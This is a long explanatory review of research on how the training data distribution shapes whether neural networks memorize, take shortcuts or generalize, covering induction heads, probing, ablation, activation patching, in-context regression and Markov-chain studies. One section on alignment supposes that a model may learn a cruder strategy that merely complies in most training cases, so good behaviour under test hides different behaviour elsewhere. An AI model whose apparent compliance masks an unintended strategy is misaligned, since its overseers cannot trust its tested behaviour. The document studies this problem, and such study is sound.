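# How the training data distribution determines which internal strategy a model adopts

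## How two models can agree on the training data and work differently

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, computes a single number (the training loss) that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The examples come from a training distribution, which describes the cases that can occur, how often each occurs, and what tends to occur with it.

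A network with a low training loss gets the training examples right, but it may do so by storing each case, applying a general rule, or using a regularity that holds only in those examples. The procedure that a trained model uses to turn an input into an output is its *strategy*. Strategies matter because those that agree on the training data can give different outputs on new inputs. *Memorization* solves the training cases with information about them stored in the weights, and it does not carry over to new cases. A *shortcut* works only because of an accidental regularity in the training data, so it fails on inputs that lack that regularity. *Generalization* is correct performance on cases absent from training.

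### Two rules for the same photographs

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs. By accident, the top-left pixel of every training photograph is red. The intended rule outputs the animal, x. A rival rule outputs x XOR y, where y is the pixel's colour, so it names the right animal if the pixel is red and the other animal if it is yellow.

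| Photograph | Top-left pixel | Output of rule x | Output of rule x XOR y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | Red | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Dog | Cat |

The two rules agree on every photograph in the training data and on any photograph held back from the same collection, so both get a perfect score on the usual test, which uses held-back data. But the rival rule is always wrong on photographs with a yellow pixel. A neural network could represent either rule about equally easily.

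Nobody expects a real classifier to fail in this way, but nothing in the data explains why it doesn't. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle in 1946. An object is *grue* if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green emerald that anyone has seen is as much evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. Preferring "green" because it is the simpler idea doesn't solve the puzzle, because Goodman pointed out that "green" would be the complicated idea for people who grew up with "grue" as a basic word.

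Aaronson and colleagues propose preferring the sparsest rule, the one that depends on the fewest features of the input. "Green" depends only on the kind of stone, while "grue" also depends on the date. They prove that a sparse rule which fits enough training examples will keep working on new data, provided that the features it uses and those the true rule uses have the same joint distribution in the new data as in training. All other features may change arbitrarily. The guarantee does not cover the rival pixel rule, because that rule uses the pixel that changed colour. The theorem also does not show that training will find a rule the guarantee covers.

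In a small test on US census data, Aaronson and colleagues trained logistic regression models, which are far simpler than neural networks, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained the models on data from California, varied how many of 711 input columns the models used, and then tested them on data from Texas. With about 100 columns, balanced accuracy was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700, it was 87.6% and 77.3%. No one could have predicted from the California test scores alone that the model with about 700 columns would score about ten points lower in Texas.

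Some pairs of strategies cannot be told apart by their outputs on any input. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) considers addition on a clock face with p hours, where sums wrap around. One system stores a separate answer for each of the p² pairs of inputs, and another applies one shared rule to all of them. The two can give identical outputs, with identical confidence, on every input. They respond differently to internal changes, because changing one stored entry alters one answer, while changing the shared rule alters many. Lžičař counts the independent ways in which small internal changes can move the predictions. For p = 11, there are 1,210 in the lookup table and 10 in the shared rule. The count depends on which internal changes one allows, so it can test a proposed mechanism but cannot discover one.

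### Transformers and the induction head

Most experiments on this subject use transformers, the architecture behind today's chat assistants. A transformer takes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it. Each position in the text then carries a running list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, through a stack of layers. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

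A layer contains two kinds of component. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for the current position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the head adds a weighted mix of information from these positions to the current one. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at one position at a time. Researchers often trace the recall of facts to MLPs. After the final layer, a language model turns the numbers at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The training loss is high when the token that came next had a low probability.

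A *circuit* is the set of components that carries out a strategy or part of one. The circuit can change while the strategy stays the same, as in work cited by Barez and colleagues where different components came to carry out the same algorithm during training.

The standard example of a circuit concerns *in-context learning*, which means working out the answer from the prompt without changing the weights. *In-weights learning* instead means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Given the made-up tokens *zob tik mur zob*, it would copy *tik* as the fifth. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain this behavior as the work of a pair of heads in different layers.

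1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" attends from each position to the one before it and copies across what it finds. Position 2 now holds "tik, after zob", position 3 "mur, after tik" and position 4 "zob, after mur".
2. In the later layer, the induction head operates at position 4, where the current token is *zob*. Its query matches any position that carries the label "after zob". Only position 2 does.
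3. The head copies the token at position 2, which is *tik*, and so raises the probability that *tik* comes next.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because the labels must exist before the induction head can match them. The procedure is the same for any tokens, so it works for pairs that never occurred in training, such as *zob tik*, which a stored table of common word pairs would not contain. But in ordinary text, the table and the circuit often make the same prediction. If an article mentions New York twice, both predict *York* after the second *New*.

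Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models. Later work, which Barez and colleagues summarise, found that some induction heads turn into "function vector heads" during training. These heads represent the task as a whole, and they come to contribute the most to in-context learning when the prompt contains a few worked examples.

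### How researchers tell strategies apart

An *out-of-distribution test* uses kinds of input that the training data excluded, chosen so that rival strategies give different answers. The yellow pixel is one example, and repeated strings of random tokens are another. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on such strings because a table of familiar token pairs doesn't help predict them. These tests are easy to run and don't require access to the model's internals. But they distinguish only between strategies the experimenter thought of, so a model that passes may be following another rule that gives the same answers on the test.

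The experimenter must also know what the training data excluded, which is hard when a model was trained on much of the web. Barez and colleagues note that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. So much of the evidence comes from small models trained on artificial data partly because they avoid this problem.

The other kind of evidence comes from *activations*, the numbers inside a model as it runs. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the property, but not that the model uses it. A flexible probe may also have learned the task itself, and researchers use control tasks to estimate how much of its success comes from that. A linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that the property is absent,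 because a nonlinear probe may do better. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages.

To find out what a model uses, researchers can apply *ablation*, in which they replace some of the activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset and measure how much performance drops. One version deletes the direction in the activations that a probe used to detect a property, then checks whether the model's accuracy falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this test can mislead whether or not accuracy falls. Jiang trained four-layer models, some of them with about 830,000 parameters, on simple tracking tasks, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new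 probe to the remaining activations, and it did as well as the original (0.988 against 0.987 in one model).

The activations held the information more than once, so the deletion had not removed it. The effect on task accuracy therefore did not prove whether the model needed the information. The result changed when Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained models of at least 130 million parameters then lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for the same number of random directions. This stricter procedure could still miss information stored in a nonlinear form.

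*Activation patching* makes a more controlled change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a building, so patching does not detect components that deal only with those shared features.

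Copying from a correct run into a spoiled one shows whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction shows whether it is *necessary*. Suppose that two heads feed a third and that either is enough. Spoiling one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tries them one at a time will dismiss both. If the third head needs both inputs, restoring only one changes nothing, and a researcher who restores them one at a time will make the same mistake. Real models do contain backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they compensated for about 70% of the loss when researchers knocked out the main component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two kinds of test can disagree about every component of an idealized model, so that patching any single one flips the answer but ablating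 any single one does not.

An intervention's effect on the prompts researchers test may also be a poor guide to its effect on other prompts. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 270 small transformers trained on strings of parentheses and found only a weak correlation (0.24) between an ablation's effect on familiar inputs and its effect on unfamiliar ones. No single intervention is therefore enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) combines four criteria: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on fresh examples.

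### Why the link from data to strategy matters for alignment

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore generalise differently. This is called *underspecification*, because the training distribution does not single out one solution. The paper applies this point to AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants.

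Most alignment methods work by changing the training data, for example by fine-tuning a model on selected examples of good conduct or training it on human preferences between answers. If several strategies fit those examples, good behaviour in training does not show which one the model has adopted. The intended strategy may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a cruder one that complies in most training cases may be easier to learn. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider standard evaluation insufficient for assurances about widely deployed, generally intelligent systems, because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. They call for a theory that connects structure in the data to structure in the model, and structure in the model to behaviour. The work includes "learning to read", or inferring what has formed inside a trained model, and "learning to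 write", or knowing which patterns to put into the data.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that trial and error may not be enough to make machine learning safe, even though the field reached its present abilities with almost no theory of this kind. They compare it to the steam engine, which was developed through practical tinkering. As engines ran at more extreme pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison shows that theory can become necessary, but not how much of it neural networks require, or when. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also respond to critics who think networks are too complicated to understand. They point to the interpretable structure that researchers have already found in large language models, though they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

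Models with equal scores can compute their answers differently, as the census example shows. Whether alignment must wait for a full theory of this is a matter of judgment, and much less clear. Researchers can make progress without one by training many small models, varying one property of the data at a time, and recording where the strategy changes. These experiments need to establish which properties of the data determine the strategy, and whether developers can choose them to get the strategy they want.

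## How the number and variety of training tasks affect memorization

The number of distinct tasks is one of the easiest properties of training data to vary. Much of the work on it uses *in-context linear regression*, a problem simple enough for researchers to calculate what a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalizer would answer. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y) that follow the rule y = w·x + noise, where x is a list of d numbers, w is a list of d weights, and w·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The weights w are the *task*. They stay fixed within a prompt but change from one prompt to the next, so the model has to infer them from the pairs and then predict y for a new x.

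The researcher draws M tasks at random before training and builds each training prompt from one of them. Each prompt has new x values and noise, so no prompt repeats, and the model can usefully memorize only the list of tasks. *Task diversity* means either the number of distinct tasks or how widely they are spread.

### Two ideal predictors

Suppose that a predictor has the list of training tasks, w₁ to w_M. The best it can do is to compare each task with the pairs in the prompt and take an average of the tasks, with more weight on those that fit better:

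ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The name of this predictor is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or *dMMSE*.

A second predictor has no list. It assumes only that tasks follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in each direction, which is the distribution the researcher drew them from. Its best estimate is *ridge regression*:

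ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the x values in the prompt, y is the list of their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a line to the pairs and shrinks the weights towards zero, more strongly when the noise is high.

Suppose each task has a single weight w, the training list contains only w = −1 and w = +1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The prompt contains one pair, x = 1 and y = 0.4. The prediction error is 0.6 for w = +1 and 1.4 for w = −1, so dMMSE assigns these tasks probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04. Its estimate of w is tanh(1.6), or about 0.92. The ridge estimate is 0.4 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.32.

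If the prompt came from the training task +1, dMMSE is nearly right and ridge is far off, but ridge is closer if the prompt came from a new task with w = 0.4. More pairs from the new task would make dMMSE worse. After ten pairs identical to the first, the dMMSE estimate would be 1.00 and the ridge estimate 0.39.

Both predictors use the prompt, so a model that memorizes in this setting still does a kind of in-context learning by using the prompt to pick out a stored task. But dMMSE always has the lower training loss, because every training prompt comes from a task on the list. A model that behaves like ridge regression has therefore not fully minimized its training loss, so it is unclear why any model trained on a finite list would generalize at all.

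### Thresholds in linear regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) compared transformers trained on different numbers of tasks with the two ideal predictors, dMMSE and ridge. Each task had eight weights, each prompt held up to 16 pairs, and the noise variance was 0.25. The main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million prompts. With up to about 64 training tasks, it matched dMMSE on those tasks and did much worse than ridge on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge.

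That change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues looked for a sharper one by adding more prompts per task without adding tasks. The extra prompts encouraged memorization up to a threshold somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000), and beyond it they brought the model's predictions closer to those of ridge regression. A smaller model with four layers had a lower threshold, near 2^11.5, or about 2,900 tasks.

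Raventós and colleagues also tested whether the model was still memorizing, only imprecisely. They built a blurred version of dMMSE, which replaces each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version. They then tested the models on tasks that lay between two training tasks. At 2¹⁵ training tasks, the main model did as well there as ridge, while dMMSE did worse.

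The threshold did not move when Raventós and colleagues trained the small models for four times as long, which is evidence against another objection, that memorization would have come with more training. But no finite experiment can settle this, and Wurgaft and colleagues have since challenged the claim that memorization stops above the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the model and the difficulty of the problem. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large model weights, lowered the threshold, but the models then performed worse. Making the small model wider or deeper raised it. The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights in a task, from about 2¹⁴ for eight weights to 2¹⁶ for 32.

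Below the threshold, training on more data from the same tasks made models worse at new tasks. It would be useful to test this in language models, but Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks and count them.

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived an exact threshold for a much simpler model. It has only attention, without MLPs and without the step that makes the attention weights add up to one. They measured the gap g between its error on new tasks and its error on training tasks. When the number of weights d is very large, the prompts are long and training data are plentiful:

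g = C(1 − M/d) if M < d, and g = 0 if M > d

C depends on the noise and on the ratio of training data to prompt length. The threshold is at M = d, where there are as many tasks as weights. A list with fewer than d tasks gives the model no examples of how tasks vary in some directions. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but Lu and colleagues' simulations agree with the formula. The corresponding gap for dMMSE closes far more slowly, because its list would need exponentially many tasks to cover the space.

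For tasks with eight weights, this formula would put the threshold at eight tasks, about two thousand times lower than in Raventós and colleagues' main model. The formula strictly applies only when d is very large, but a more important difference is that linear attention cannot represent dMMSE, as Turnbull and Simon point out in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), so it cannot memorize the list in that sense. The threshold at M = d is where the tasks become varied enough to teach the general rule. A full transformer can learn the general rule and still go on to memorize the list, so it takes many more tasks to prevent memorization.

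*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. Extra training tasks then help only if the test tasks vary in similar directions. If the directions match poorly, adding training tasks can increase the error on the test tasks, probably because it tunes the model more precisely to directions that matter little in the test.

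Letey and colleagues also found that when there are few training tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks occupy can work better than training on the test distribution itself. They tested their measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks in a two-layer transformer with standard attention. Its rank correlation with the errors on different sets of test tasks was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for a much simpler measure.

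### Four phases in a two-layer transformer

These regression studies infer the strategy from a model's predictions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) also traces the circuits. Its tasks are *Markov chains*, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Gibson and colleagues drew K chains, each with ten states and its own table of these probabilities, and trained a two-layer transformer with 64-dimensional embeddings to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states.

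A model can use the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs, and it can either estimate probabilities from the sequence alone or use the sequence to identify a stored chain. Gibson and colleagues call the four resulting strategies 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 1-Mem and 2-Mem.

A smaller example with two states, A and B, shows the differences. Suppose there are two training chains, one that switches states 90% of the time and one that stays in the same state 90% of the time. The sequence so far is A B A B A.

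| Strategy | What it takes from the sequence | Probability that B comes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | 0.43 |
| 2-Gen | What followed A on earlier occasions | 0.75 |
| 1-Mem | Which stored chain fits the frequencies of the states | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | Which stored chain fits the pairs of neighbouring states | 0.90 |

Both chains spend half their time in each state, so 1-Mem cannot distinguish them and gives B a probability of 0.50. The pairs almost certainly come from the switching chain, so 2-Mem already makes a confident prediction after five states. The generalizing strategies add one to every count to avoid overconfidence after a few observations, so 2-Gen gives B a probability of 0.75 even though B followed A both times. 2-Gen needs a longer sequence to become as accurate as 2-Mem, but it works for any chain.

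Gibson and colleagues found a different circuit for each strategy. In 1-Gen, the first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and the first MLP turns the resulting frequencies into a prediction. This circuit barely uses the current state. 1-Mem computes the same average first, but its two MLPs then combine it with the current state to retrieve probabilities from a stored table.

The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical version of the induction head. It averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current state, rather than copying what followed one of them. In the example, it would average what followed each earlier A.

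For 2-Mem, the model uses what Gibson and colleagues call a *task recognition head*:

1. The first attention layer and the first MLP encode each pair of neighbouring states as a list of numbers.
2. The second attention layer averages these lists over the sequence. The result is a *task vector*, which identifies the chain.
3. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and produces that chain's probabilities for the next state.

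To test this account, Gibson and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a sequence from one chain and replaced its task vector with one from another chain. The model then predicted according to the second chain's table, even though the prompt had not changed.

A task recognition head can also generalize to new chains, so finding one in a model is not enough to show that the model memorizes. Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that contained only the essential parts of this circuit and could not form an induction head. It came close to the accuracy of 2-Gen on new chains when the number of chains was very large and its task vector had at least about 100 numbers, enough for every entry in a ten-by-ten table.

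### Why generalization can be temporary

Every model in the experiment began with 1-Gen. Models trained on few chains moved on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. Models trained on more than about 94 chains switched abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. Gibson and colleagues call this first threshold K₁*.

The switch is abrupt because the two halves of the induction head depend on each other. Attending to the previous state helps little until the second layer can match on it, and the second layer can do little matching until the first layer supplies the pairs. Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer with eight main parameters and found that weak regularities in the data get both halves started. For instance, averaged over many chains, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the state just before the current one, so attending to the previous state slightly improves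 the model's predictions. When the researchers removed this regularity, attention to the previous state initially grew more slowly.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold K₁* to a difference in speed. The 2-Gen circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer as the number of chains grows. Below 94 chains, memorization is faster, and the induction head never forms. Two interventions support this explanation. When they slowed down learning in the 2-Gen circuit alone, the threshold roughly doubled. When they fed the identity of the chain directly into the second MLP, which makes memorizing faster, the threshold rose about tenfold.

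Of 64 models trained on 94 chains with different random seeds, some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps. So near the threshold, the number of chains does not determine which strategy a model adopts.

Above K₁*, 2-Gen may still be only temporary. It forms first, but 2-Mem can reach a lower training loss because it needs less of the sequence to predict well when the chain is on the training list. As training continues, the model gradually replaces 2-Gen with 2-Mem. Its predictions for new chains get worse while its training loss keeps falling, so a test halfway through training would overestimate how well the final model predicts new chains.

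Gibson and colleagues argue that above a second threshold, K₂*, the model stops memorizing the chains because it can't store them accurately enough to lower the loss. The main limit seems to be the second MLP, which turns task vectors into probabilities. In the smaller network, removing one hidden layer from this MLP lowered the threshold about tenfold, but adding a layer to the MLP that encodes the pairs hardly changed it.

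| Number of training chains | Strategies in order |
| --- | --- |
| Below K₁* (about 94) | 1-Gen, 1-Mem, 2-Mem |
| Between K₁* and K₂* | 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 2-Mem |
| Above K₂* (perhaps 5,000 to 7,000) | 1-Gen, 2-Gen |

The evidence for K₂* is weaker than for K₁*, because Gibson and colleagues estimated K₂* by extrapolation. They measured the time between 2-Gen appearing and the training loss falling below the best that 2-Gen can achieve. This time grew roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂* − K)², which would make it infinite at about 7,000 chains. They also measured the share of chains that the model memorized, and a straight line fitted to those results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. A model trained on more chains than either estimate might still begin to memorize after much longer training.

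The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in linear regression looks more like K₂* than K₁*. Below it, their small models also moved first towards the generalizing solution and then away from it, and they turned away later in training when there were more tasks. The threshold also rose when the small model had more capacity, as expected if storage were the limit.

### Spread and statistical shape

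A large set of training tasks can still have little variety. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the spread of tasks directly. They again used linear regression, this time with ten weights per task, and treated each task as a point on a sphere. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole. A cap with a half-angle of 15° contains only very similar tasks, and one with a half-angle of 180° is the whole sphere. They then tested ten-layer transformers out of distribution, on tasks from outside the cap, including some close to the opposite pole.

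Models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere. An ideal predictor based on the training distribution could not do this, because it would only use tasks from inside the cap. With a noise variance of 0.25, the threshold rose to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap already covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so this extrapolation is smaller than it may sound. But coverage alone does not explain the threshold, which stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75%. The threshold also stayed near 120° in models with two, three and ten layers.

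With short prompts, models trained on narrow caps predicted new tasks inside the cap better than ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line without assuming which tasks are likely. The models needed fewer examples because the training data had already narrowed down the possible tasks.

Goddard and colleagues then varied the spread and number of tasks together, training 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each. With too few tasks, models failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks in a narrow cap, they generalized within it but not beyond. They generalized to the whole sphere only when the tasks were numerous and widely spread. A developer who tested only on new tasks from the training range could not tell the last two cases apart.

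Turnbull and Simon argue that the number of tasks matters mainly because it changes the statistics of the list. The pair −1 and +1 from the earlier example has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the same as the Gaussian distribution that ridge regression assumes. A learner that used only the mean and variance could not distinguish the two, so nothing would pull its estimates towards −1 or +1. The two differ only in higher-order statistics, such as the average of w⁴, which is 1 for the pair and 3 for the Gaussian. A longer random list resembles the Gaussian more closely in these statistics too, which leaves less for a model to memorize.

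Turnbull and Simon's theory concerns kernel regression, which combines fixed features of the input instead of learning new ones. It learns the simpler parts of a function first. They show that the simplest parts of the memorizing solution depend mainly on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, and that together these parts approximate ridge regression. The more complex parts depend on higher-order statistics and move the predictions towards the training tasks. Kernel regression therefore generalizes first and memorizes later, even though it has no circuits that could compete, so temporary generalization alone is not evidence of competing circuits. Gibson and colleagues have stronger evidence for them because they intervened on the circuits directly.

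Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. They trained each model on a list of 256 tasks, each with eight weights. The lists all had a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction, but they differed in *kurtosis*, a fourth-order statistic that reflects how common extreme values are. Kurtosis here is measured relative to a Gaussian, whose value is zero. All the models first approached ridge regression. Those trained on an ordinary random list then began to memorize. When Turnbull and Simon reduced the kurtosis to 30% of its original value, memorization began later. When they reduced it to zero, the models kept generalizing until training ended.

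The number of tasks was the same in all these runs, so it cannot explain the difference. In a more extreme case, Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed features on four tasks, each with three weights. They chose the tasks to have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and showed no sign of memorizing after a billion samples. In theory it would memorize eventually, because even a balanced set of four tasks differs from a Gaussian in some higher-order statistic.

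## How repetition and word frequency affect the use of the prompt

In the regression and Markov chain experiments, every training task was equally common, but in text a few words make up much of the total and most words are rare. A rare word, such as a surname, also tends to occur several times in one article and then hardly anywhere else, a pattern called *burstiness*. Both the uneven word frequencies and burstiness affect whether a model answers from the prompt or from its weights.

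### Reading a label or recalling it

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task that most of this work uses. Its images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each character has a numeric label that stays the same throughout training. A prompt contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model has to predict.

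In a bursty prompt, three of the eight pairs show the same character as the query. The model can find a matching image and copy its label, or it can ignore the pairs and recall the label from its weights. A second character also appears three times, so giving the most common label doesn't work. In the remaining prompts, the characters are drawn at random, so the query's character is usually absent from the pairs and only recall works.

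Since both strategies succeed on bursty prompts, Chan and colleagues used two out-of-distribution tests to tell them apart:

- The in-context test shows four drawings each of two characters that the model never saw in training. Their labels are 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt, so stored labels are useless. A guess between the two is right half the time.
- The in-weights test keeps the training labels but leaves the query's character out of the eight pairs, so there is nothing to copy. A guess is usually right one time in 1,600.

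The model was a 12-layer transformer with about 830,000 parameters. When Chan and colleagues raised the share of bursty prompts, the model did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights test. They then kept 90% of the prompts bursty and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. Each increase improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Each character was rarer in the larger sets, but this only partly explains the decline, because the model with 1,600 characters was much further behind in memorizing them even after the same number of exposures per character.

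Varying the images of each character had a similar effect. The model used the prompt least when every character had a single fixed image, and more when the images had random noise or came from 20 different people. This surprised Chan and colleagues, because variation also makes it harder to match the query to an image in the prompt, but it evidently hindered recall more. Giving each character several possible labels, but using only one in each prompt, also strengthened in-context learning.

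The architecture also mattered. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the same data with many different settings, and none scored above chance on the in-context test.

In this task, burstiness is either present or absent, but in real text the examples in a prompt can be more or less similar to the query. *Contrast Matters* (2026) extends the idea to degrees of similarity in language tasks and finds that the examples also need to differ from one another, or a model may learn to copy labels from the prompt indiscriminately.

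### How skewed frequencies can be

In a *Zipfian* distribution, the item of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r^α. An exponent α of 0 makes all items equally common, and higher exponents concentrate the data on a few. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of about 1. For 12,800 characters, the formula gives these shares:

| Exponent | Most common character | Ten most common together | What Chan and colleagues' models learned |
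| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.08% | Use of the prompt |
| 1 | 10% | 29% | Both |
| 2 | 61% | 94% | Recall of common characters |

Of the exponents that Chan and colleagues tested, only an exponent of 1 gave scores clearly above chance on both tests. They caution that the best value may differ in other training setups. Even at 1, the models recalled only the ten most common characters, and recall of the rest was at chance at every exponent. But the in-context score counts only the model's preference between the labels 0 and 1. When all labels were allowed, models trained at exponent 1 often gave one that was not in the prompt, and their accuracy was lower, though still well above chance.

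### The sudden appearance of an induction head

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller network with two single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier. Random lists of numbers replaced the images, and there were 32 labels. Burstiness, more classes and more variation within a class all made the network rely more on the prompt, and an exponent of 1 again produced both abilities.

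In-context learning developed in two stages. The network first learned to pick any one of the eight labels in the prompt, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Much later, accuracy jumped to nearly 100% as the two heads formed an induction head.

Reddy then replaced the two attention layers with a formula with only two adjustable numbers, one for the strength of each head's attention pattern. With the classifier attached, this reduced model responded to burstiness, class number, variation and skew the same way the full network did. An induction head and a classifier that can memorize are therefore enough to produce all these effects, at least in this task.

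As in Gibson and colleagues' Markov chain models, the jump is abrupt because the parts of the circuit, which here include the classifier, are of little use without one another. According to Reddy, the early guessing stage starts the process by training the classifier to read labels from the prompt. To test this, Reddy cut the number of labels to eight and put all of them in every prompt, so that guessing from the prompt no longer helped. Only two of six runs of the reduced model then found the in-context solution.

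The length of the wait also depends on the data. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that, in a similar recall task, the wait grew in proportion to the number of pairs in the prompt raised to the power 2.25. Doubling the number of pairs would make the wait nearly five times as long.

Reddy describes the choice of strategy as a race between memorization and the formation of an induction head. At an exponent of 1, the network memorizes the common classes quickly, but the many rare classes keep the loss high until an induction head forms. The loss is then so low that memorization stops. At higher exponents, the rare classes contribute too little to the loss for the induction head to form.

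### Individual models and people

An average over several models can show both abilities even if no single model has both. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) looked at models one at a time in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, and also ran experiments with 530 people. Participants saw seven pictures and seven digits alternating around a ring, with a query picture in the middle. During training, the ring always contained a copy of the query picture, and the correct digit was three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told the participants this rule. They could either discover it or memorize the digit for each picture from the feedback.

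In the first experiment, people had 150 training trials. At an exponent of 0, every query picture was new, while at an exponent of 4, a single picture was the query 139 times. The transformers had two layers with one head each and learned an equivalent task. Chance accuracy was about 10%.

| Learner and test | Exponent 0 | Exponent 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, new pictures (rule needed) | 85.7% | 17.0% |
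| People, familiar pictures (memory needed) | 7.3% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, new pictures | About 100% | About 10% |
| Transformers, familiar pictures | About 10% | About 100% |

Both groups switched strategy at an exponent of about 1, but almost no individual learned both strategies. Of the transformers, 27% used only the prompt and 67% used only memory. The remaining 7%, all trained at an exponent of 1, had memorized some pictures and picked a random digit from the prompt for the others. Models with up to ten layers and four heads per layer showed the same division.

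Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield conclude that the "sweet spot" at an exponent of 1 exists only in group averages. Chan and colleagues averaged over three runs, which could hide a division between models with one ability and models with the other. But their models had eight heads per layer and learned from real drawings, so some may still have had both abilities.

A mixed distribution worked better. When half the queries came from a uniform distribution and half from one with an exponent of 2, 31 of 50 transformers and 17 of 50 people did well on both tests. Reddy had also trained single networks to both copy and recall by mixing prompts that required copying with prompts that required recall. Mixing varied and repetitive data therefore seems a more dependable way to get both abilities than finding the right exponent.

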